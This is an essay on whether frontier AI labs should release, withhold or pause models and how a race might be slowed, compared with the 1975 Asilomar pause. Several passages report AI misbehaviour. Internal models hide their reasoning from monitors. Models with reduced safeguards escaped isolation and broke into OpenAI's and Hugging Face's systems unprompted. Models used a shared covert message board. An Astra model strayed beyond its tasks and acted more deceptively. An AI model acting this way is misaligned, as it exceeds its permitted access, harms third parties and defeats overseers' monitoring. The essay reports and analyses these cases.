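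OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 essay that the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", might one day outweigh the benefits, in which case it would significantly change its plans. It didn't explain how anyone would know when this had happened.

Experience with one model is also less useful if the next one works differently. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), researchers describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or mislead human monitors about it. A lab that learned to monitor a released model by reading its reasoning could find that the method doesn't work on the next model.

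OpenAI now cites its initial refusal to release the full GPT-2 as an example of excessive caution from when it expected a sudden leap to AGI. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, disagrees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that releasing GPT-2 in stages already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. If he is right, a lab can deploy iteratively and still keep its best model back for nine months, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

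### Does delay lead to a bigger jump?

An overhang is a store of unused progress. People who worry about overhangs think that holding AI back now will make it advance in a larger, more sudden jump later. Christiano made a version of this argument in his defence of RLHF. OpenAI also thinks a slower transition to very powerful AI is easier to make safe.

A delay makes the next jump bigger only if something useful accumulates in the meantime. If a lab delays only its releases, its models keep improving. As an invented example, suppose a lab's best model gains one point a month on some test and the lab normally releases a new version every three months. The public sees steps of three points. If the lab releases nothing for a year, the next step is twelve points, and nobody outside the lab has had practice with the three versions in between.

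Holding back a model makes the next step the public sees larger only if no rival fills the gap. When several labs are close together, one lab withholding a model hardly changes what the public sees. A short delay to a single model doesn't make the step larger either, since the same model arrives later. The step grows when a lab skips a model and releases its successor instead. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI decided in September not to release the model because the new agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. Unless rivals released something in between, anyone waiting for that version would face a larger step when a later one arrived.

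If the lab stops training too, its models stop improving, but chips, research ideas and data may still accumulate. The computing power used for frontier training has been growing fivefold a year. If companies kept building at that rate through a one-year halt, a lab could then start a training run five times larger than its last. But investors may not keep paying for chips that nobody uses for training, and engineers would face several generations of problems at once. If every lab stopped and chip orders fell, labs would have much less catching up to do when training resumed.

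Even a complete catch-up doesn't normally make AI arrive earlier than it would have without the halt. Suppose labs would reach some dangerous level in 30 months, and they all stop for 12:

| Share of the lost progress that labs recover | Date they reach the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| None | Month 42 |
| Half | Month 36 |
| All | Month 30 |

In the last row, society gets a quiet year followed by much faster progress to the same point. Whether that is worse than steady progress depends on how people use the quiet year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes an August 2026 estimate by Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation that only about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on how to align and control AI that improves itself. A halt could be worth the faster progress afterwards if it moved hundreds more people onto that work, but probably not if they spent it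 waiting for permission to resume.

Labs can also have unused progress in their existing models. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from later training. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that if labs capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". So a partial halt could still leave labs many ways to make a large jump in capability.

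OpenAI saw danger in a sudden jump, but it still expected that labs would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments, if only to give society time to adapt. The overhang argument therefore supports planning how a delay will end more strongly than it supports releasing a particular model now.

### Models that never leave the lab

Some employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, according to the Axios report of November 2026, for which Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources. Some thought researchers could solve the problems of controlling the models, while others thought companies should stop training new ones entirely.

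An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release that needs its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

A model can cause harm before it is released, as an incident in 2026 showed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards. The models got past the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. A rule against releasing dangerous models would not have protected Hugging Face, since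 no customer was involved. Mowshowitz adds that the models OpenAI was training had had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months, and that OpenAI noticed only after the hack.

A lab can also keep using a model that it doesn't release. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. A lab that doesn't sell its best model loses revenue, but it can give its researchers the chips that would otherwise have served customers. Lawmakers and other companies, however, make plans based on weaker public models. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. He suspected that new models would be private by default by then.

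All this is a good argument against trusting secrecy, but a weaker one for releasing the model. The lab's researchers can use a model whether or not the public can, so releasing it doesn't take away their advantage. Release does give outsiders information, but a lab can also provide some of that by publishing test results, reporting accidents or letting evaluators work inside the company. Kaplan has proposed embedded evaluators, according to The Rupture Brief.

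The main weakness of these alternatives is that the lab controls what outsiders see, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. People using a released model can test it however they like, but they would still need a right to inspect the lab to see how it uses the model internally.

Keeping a model private doesn't necessarily avoid alarming rivals either. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Any competitor could tell from those results how strong the models were. A lab that publishes its private model's results may therefore alarm rivals almost as much as it would by releasing the model, without letting outsiders test it.

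### Do rivals copy a careful lab?

Anthropic responds to the charge that it fuels a race by arguing that careful labs have to be in the race to change it. A lab needs revenue to train frontier models and attract researchers, and governments give more attention to a company at the frontier. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". If Anthropic succeeds, rivals will copy its safety practices to make more money too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

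The best evidence for this is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the company pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. By the time Perrigo wrote about it in 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing an AI if its risk reached a critical level and the company couldn't reduce it, according to a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders that Mowshowitz reprints.

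Companies may also have adopted safety policies because governments were pushing them to, and not only because of Anthropic's example. Sixteen leading labs signed safety commitments at a global summit, and OpenAI says its own policy helped inspire those commitments. Anthropic can also copy other labs. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's.

Examples of rivals copying a practice are harder to find when it becomes expensive. OpenAI reportedly cut the time for safety testing in 2025, after adopting its own policy, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, had warned Perrigo that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

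In August 2026 Sanders asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to honour their pledges and pause. OpenAI had promised to halt development if a model reached a critical level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. It restricted access to Astra when the model seemed to be reaching that level, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. The pause was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability as the reasons for concern, so the pause is poor evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example.

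Anthropic published the policy that rivals most clearly copied in 2023, when GPT-4 was still the best public model. Anthropic didn't release a better one until March 2024. A lab can apparently influence others without selling the best model, although Anthropic was close enough to the frontier for them to take notice. This weakens the case for releasing a model far better than any already public.

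Every lab can also tell itself that it is the careful one. If Anthropic releases a model to keep OpenAI from setting the standard, and OpenAI releases one to keep Anthropic from doing so, both speed up the field and neither gains influence. A lab that relies on this argument should be able to name a burdensome safety practice that its competitors adopted sooner because of the release, and give some reason to think the practice prevents more harm than the release causes.

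### Are the warnings sincere?

Some critics think labs warn about releasing AI because the warnings are good for business. Strict rules are easier for a rich company to follow than for a small one, so an established lab may welcome them. Perrigo reports that both AI sceptics and people who want faster development have accused Anthropic of this. Amodei flatly denied that much of what Anthropic was proposing would benefit big companies.

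The dispute was still going in August 2026. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Kahn (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks compared Amodei's plans to the American agency that licenses drivers. Amodei compares them to the rules for aircraft and wants compulsory technical testing for frontier models. But Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accuses him of asking for too little, because he had proposed starting with transparency laws while predicting that powerful AI was only a year or two away. Either a sincere person trying to get a law passed or a company that wanted rules it could easily meet might start with modest proposals.

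The other charge is that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus credits Anthropic with "some admirable restraint" but quotes a friend who thinks outsiders can't tell justified panic from marketing. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds that Anthropic published too little to judge. He notes that Anthropic reported that Mythos and security contractors agreed on the severity of its findings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model raised false alarms. The security company Aisle had also reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models.

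Certain observations would help to distinguish a sincere restriction from a self-serving one:

| What to look for | More likely if sincere | More likely if self-serving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | No more than safety requires | Wide advertising of the model's powers | None for Claude in 2022, a great deal for Mythos |
| Admissions | Faults that put customers off | Only impressive abilities | OpenAI shelved an Astra model that strayed beyond its tasks |
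| Outside checks | Outsiders can test the claim of danger | The lab chooses the examples | Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, but the public had no false-alarm rate |
| Who must comply | The lab as well as everyone else | Only customers and rivals | Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 did not cover its own research |
| When it ends | When the lab fixes the stated problem | When a competitor launches | Unclear for Mythos, because Fable 5 had new safeguards but also followed GPT-5.5 |

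A company's admissions of its model's faults are probably the best evidence that its caution is sincere. Customers may want a model more if they hear that it is too powerful to release, but few will want one that goes beyond its instructions. Publicity is harder to interpret. Anthropic had to tell defenders something about Mythos so that they could prepare, and a company can give such a warning sincerely while also enjoying the attention.

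Giving up money or time is good evidence too, but outsiders can rarely check how much a company gave up. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch story, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks and said no safety incident had forced the delay. Both companies were describing their own sacrifices, and either might have needed some of that time anyway.

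A warning can be true even when it serves the interests of the company that gives it. Anthropic may have had something to gain from its warning about Mythos, but the AI Security Institute's tests confirmed that the model could complete a simulated attack that no earlier model had finished. Motives matter most when outsiders have only the company's word, which is why Schneier wants independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures.

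### Four options for a lab

A lab with a powerful new model can release it fully, give it to selected outsiders, keep it for internal use, or stop training similar models. The table assumes that other labs make their own decisions.

| Option | Effect on rivals | Effect on the lab's own speed | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Largest, because they see the model, lose customers to it and can copy it | Brings in money for research, but customers use staff time and chips | Widest, though users can't see what happens inside the lab |
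| Limited release | Less copying and fewer lost customers, but an announcement can still alarm them | Internal use continues, with less revenue and fewer customers to serve | Depends on who gets access and what they may test |
| Internal use only | Smallest of these three if the model stays secret | Internal use continues and more chips are free for research, but revenue is lost | Least, unless the lab lets evaluators in |
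| Stopping training | Nothing new to copy, but a chance to take the lead | Slows it most | More time to study existing models, but outsiders must check that training has stopped |

Limited release varies more than the other options. Schneier wants access for academic researchers and for specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial control systems, whose knowledge fifty large organisations can't replace. That would improve scrutiny without giving rivals much to copy. OpenAI has also suggested releasing tools that an AI develops rather than the AI itself. For instance, a lab could publish software fixes written by a private model. The public would get some of the benefit, but nobody outside the lab would learn how the model behaves.

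People disagree about whether one lab should stop alone. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, argued in August that nobody at a frontier lab should be working on capabilities, because if one lab stops, it is easier for the others to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less confident in disagreeing than two weeks earlier. Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab would change which lab leads but achieve much less than a joint pause.

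A lab can stop training new models and still release the ones it has already built. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was slowing development but thought it could still release finished models, provided that the shared message board had not affected their training. A lab that did both would keep its revenue and let the public test its models. Rivals would still react to the launch, but the lab would not be building a stronger successor for them to compete with.

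Safety checks can also come before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A review just before launch would have come too late to find the message board before any model reached Hugging Face's systems, but a review during training might have found it in time.

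## Can a race be slowed or reversed once it has begun?

Labs can slow parts of a race, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Nobody has yet slowed the whole field, and some effects of a launch are permanent. The claim that a race "cannot be reversed" covers several effects that last for very different lengths of time.

### What lasts and what doesn't

Knowledge lasts longest, because rivals can't unlearn that a technique works. They can still choose not to use it, but any later slowdown is harder to maintain because a lab that abandons the slowdown already knows what to build.

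Access is easier to take back when the lab runs the model on its own computers, as the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models showed in June 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called that use of the controls unprecedented.

Investment, staff and expectations fall in between. A company can cancel chip orders and lay people off, but at great cost. Roughly 40% of the value of the US stock market now depends on hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A sharp reversal would therefore hurt many people outside the labs.

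A slowdown in research need not leave chips idle, because labs can use them to serve customers. The harder problem is that investors value labs partly for models that don't exist yet, but those expectations can soften. Siegler noticed in August that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. Both companies are large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes that position easier to take.

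Companies can change release dates and review standards within weeks. Google sped up its reviews soon after ChatGPT came out, and its managers could have slowed them down again just as quickly. If a launch only makes rivals release earlier or test less, its effects are reversible in principle, but competition may keep anyone from reversing them. A launch is more likely to have irreversible effects if it reveals a new technique or draws in a lot of money.

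### Promises that give way under competition

A race works like a ratchet if labs lower their standards when rivals get ahead and don't raise them again. The clearest evidence of this is that Anthropic dropped a promise.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models were becoming more dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued in the new version that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors racing ahead. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

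Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the change was meant to show that Anthropic was "open for business". She also thought the policy had always paid too little attention to the harm that existing chatbots do. Kaplan and Khlaaf disagree about Anthropic's motives, but on either account the company was responding to market pressure. The episode is evidence that competition weakens promises, but since neither of them blamed a particular launch, it provides little evidence of how much any one release contributes.

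Other promises have exceptions for competition written into them. Three safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025 contain such clauses:

- In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
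- In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.
- In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

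The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make a weapon, a developer prevents less harm by refusing to help them. The reasoning is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds its own danger, however careless the rival was.

The clauses could also set off a chain in which one lab drops a safeguard, a second relaxes its own in response, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards at each step, but if the rival relaxes further, so can OpenAI. A duty to restore the safeguards once the rival improved would make the process easier to reverse. Because OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, outsiders should at least be able to tell if it uses the clause.

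### Who slowed down in 2026?

Between July and November, people at the leading labs talked more about slowing down than ever before, and some of that talk affected what the labs did.

| When | What happened | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| July | Lab employees asked for tools to pace AI development | Nothing directly |
| Summer | OpenAI paused some frontier training | One lab slowed down for a while |
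| September | Lab leaders called for restraint | Anthropic let in outside evaluators |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers waited until November for a new version |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord | Promises of audits, with no limit on speed |
| November | Anthropic delayed a training run and adopted a waiting period | One lab put off its next model by at least six weeks |

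A total of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's Pachocki, signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

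The statement was only words, but it may have made later action easier. In some game-theory models, labs slow down only if they expect their rivals to do the same. Each signatory could now see that senior people at competing labs also wanted the option of slowing down.

In September the warnings became blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours.

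Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and those countries' governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November Amodei had reported that evaluators had started work. The other two depend on people outside the company.

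Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a launch that took away two months of preparation time in 2023 did less harm to safety research than one that does so today. Lawmakers work more slowly, so the earlier months might have been just as useful to them.

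It is also fair to ask why the leading lab should set the pace for the others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A rule that slowed every lab equally would preserve Anthropic's lead. This gives labs that are behind a reason to refuse the rule, even if it is a good idea.

OpenAI made the first real sacrifices, pausing part of its frontier training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It then released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and five days later announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. So even with the pause, its most capable model was already well ahead of the one it was selling.

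Later that month OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the version that had strayed beyond its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

This is good evidence that a lab in the middle of a race can still enforce a standard that costs it money, but weaker evidence of a slowdown. Customers got a new version about a month later than planned, and OpenAI evidently kept developing models in the meantime. The company attributed the delay to the model's behaviour rather than to a wish to calm its rivals. A harmless but startling model would presumably have passed the same tests.

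OpenAI's lobbying also fits poorly with its calls for restraint. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, complained in September that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they agreed to:

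1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, thought the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI announced many products the same day, including a personal assistant meant to work more independently.

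The accord might still make AI safer without slowing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates what would happen if audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. In the paper's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The drop would be limited partly because labs that felt safer would race harder, raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same spending on safety and a common limit on research, the risk would be about 4%. These figures depend on invented starting conditions, but the difference between them is a good reason not to treat an agreement about audits as an agreement about speed. Turning the four layers into law would still leave each lab free to go as fast as it liked.

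### Anthropic's delay and its speed limit

Anthropic has done the most to slow its own work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't far enough along by then. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

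Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause alone, Anthropic chose to delay alone, which shows that a lab can become more cautious during a race. But rivals can rely much less on a delay that the lab can end whenever it likes than on a promise, which lets them know in advance what the lab will do.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one. Because they keep working with the old model during the wait, 14 days of waiting would set the lab back by only a little over two days, and 60 to 90 days would set it back by 10 to 15. If the new model made research ten times faster, the 14-day wait would set the lab back by almost 13 days. The rule therefore does little at present, but it would slow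 a lab much more if AI began improving itself very quickly, which is what Amodei wants the rule to prevent.

### Why labs find it hard to slow down together

A lab that agrees to slow down needs to know that the others aren't secretly going faster. The July signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace development across the whole frontier. The most important of these tools is probably a way to check compliance.

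Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators place in banks, could do some of this checking inside a company. They could see which training runs the lab had started and how it was using its models, unless the lab hid a project from them. Checking between countries is harder because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors into its labs. For future work, IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify its use, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other country's help.

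American antitrust law is another obstacle because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement to release better products more slowly looks a lot like one. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

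The subscribers may well lose, since saying similar things in public is not an agreement. But the threat of such lawsuits can discourage companies from discussing the details that a real agreement would need, such as how large a training run may be. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan notes that American guidelines judge some joint research and standard-setting by weighing benefits against harms, and suggests treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. The problem would mostly disappear if a law set the limit, because companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another.

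American officials have resisted a slowdown because of China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that China's government dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI.

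Amodei's own plan helps explain the suspicion. He wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips, and he writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The Chinese government could easily see this as a plan to slow China more than the United States.

The size of the American lead limits how long the United States can slow down alone. Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four months, so the United States could delay for six weeks and stay ahead, but not for the year or two that Amodei would like, unless Chinese labs slow down as well. They might do so involuntarily if they have fewer chips and fewer new American models to copy. Otherwise, a long slowdown needs China's agreement. The two governments took a small step in September, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI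 incidents to each other. The hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, but countries that can't tell each other about accidents are unlikely to agree on anything more ambitious.

Investors are the last of the main obstacles, though the evidence about them is mixed. AI shares fell in September after the lab leaders called for a slowdown. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on 30 November, when it announced its delay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) links the rise to the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company whose shares had dropped below their initial price the week before. Still, the two reactions are compatible, because investors may accept a short delay at one company if it makes them trust that company more, and still fear an industry-wide slowdown that would threaten every company's growth.

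A lab can try to avoid pressure from the stock market for a while by staying private. Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

A law that bound every American lab would reduce several of these problems at once. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing of frontier development. Congress had passed little AI legislation by then. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though Trump could still refuse to sign a bill.

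### The pause in genetic engineering, 1974–75

Biologists once agreed to stop a promising line of research and later restarted it on agreed terms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, which made such work possible in many laboratories.

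In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but by most accounts scientists complied.

The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists and some from abroad, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed equipment and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which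 paid for much of American biology, turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years when the feared accidents didn't happen.

| Condition | Genetic engineering, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did researchers raise the alarm themselves? | Yes | Yes |
| Could only a few groups do the work? | Fairly few, but the number was growing | Yes at the frontier, with others months behind |
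| Was it clear what to stop? | Yes, two kinds of experiment | Partly, since large training runs are easier to define than dangerous abilities |
| Who paid? | Mostly governments | Mostly private investors and customers |
| How much money was at stake? | Little as yet | Trillions of dollars in company value |
| Did governments see a race? | Not openly | Yes |
| Was there an agreed way to restart safely? | Yes, after seven months | No |

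The source of the money probably made the greatest difference. A biologist who ignored the rules could lose the grants that paid for the laboratory. No single funder has that power over OpenAI or Anthropic. The stakes were also low enough for scientists to wait. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first companies to commercialise the technique, until 1976, after the pause had ended.

By 1978 Genentech and university teams at Harvard and in San Francisco were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Rules on human DNA were so strict that the Harvard team took its work to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, which won, built its insulin genes from chemicals, a method the rules treated more leniently. The rules slowed some competitors more than others and affected how they worked, but they didn't stop the race. A limit on one kind of AI training could similarly push labs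 towards another.

The case is less encouraging about rival governments than it first appears. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that would use the new techniques to develop biological weapons. The pause in open research survived because Biopreparat stayed secret and because most scientists weren't competing with a weapons programme. American and Chinese officials already suspect each other over AI, so an agreement between them could not rest on trust in the same way.

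AI also has no safeguard equivalent to the weakened bacteria. The biologists could end their pause after seven months because they had found precautions that most of them considered good enough. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Labs can still pause without such a plan, as they did in 2026, but they will find it hard to agree on when to start again.
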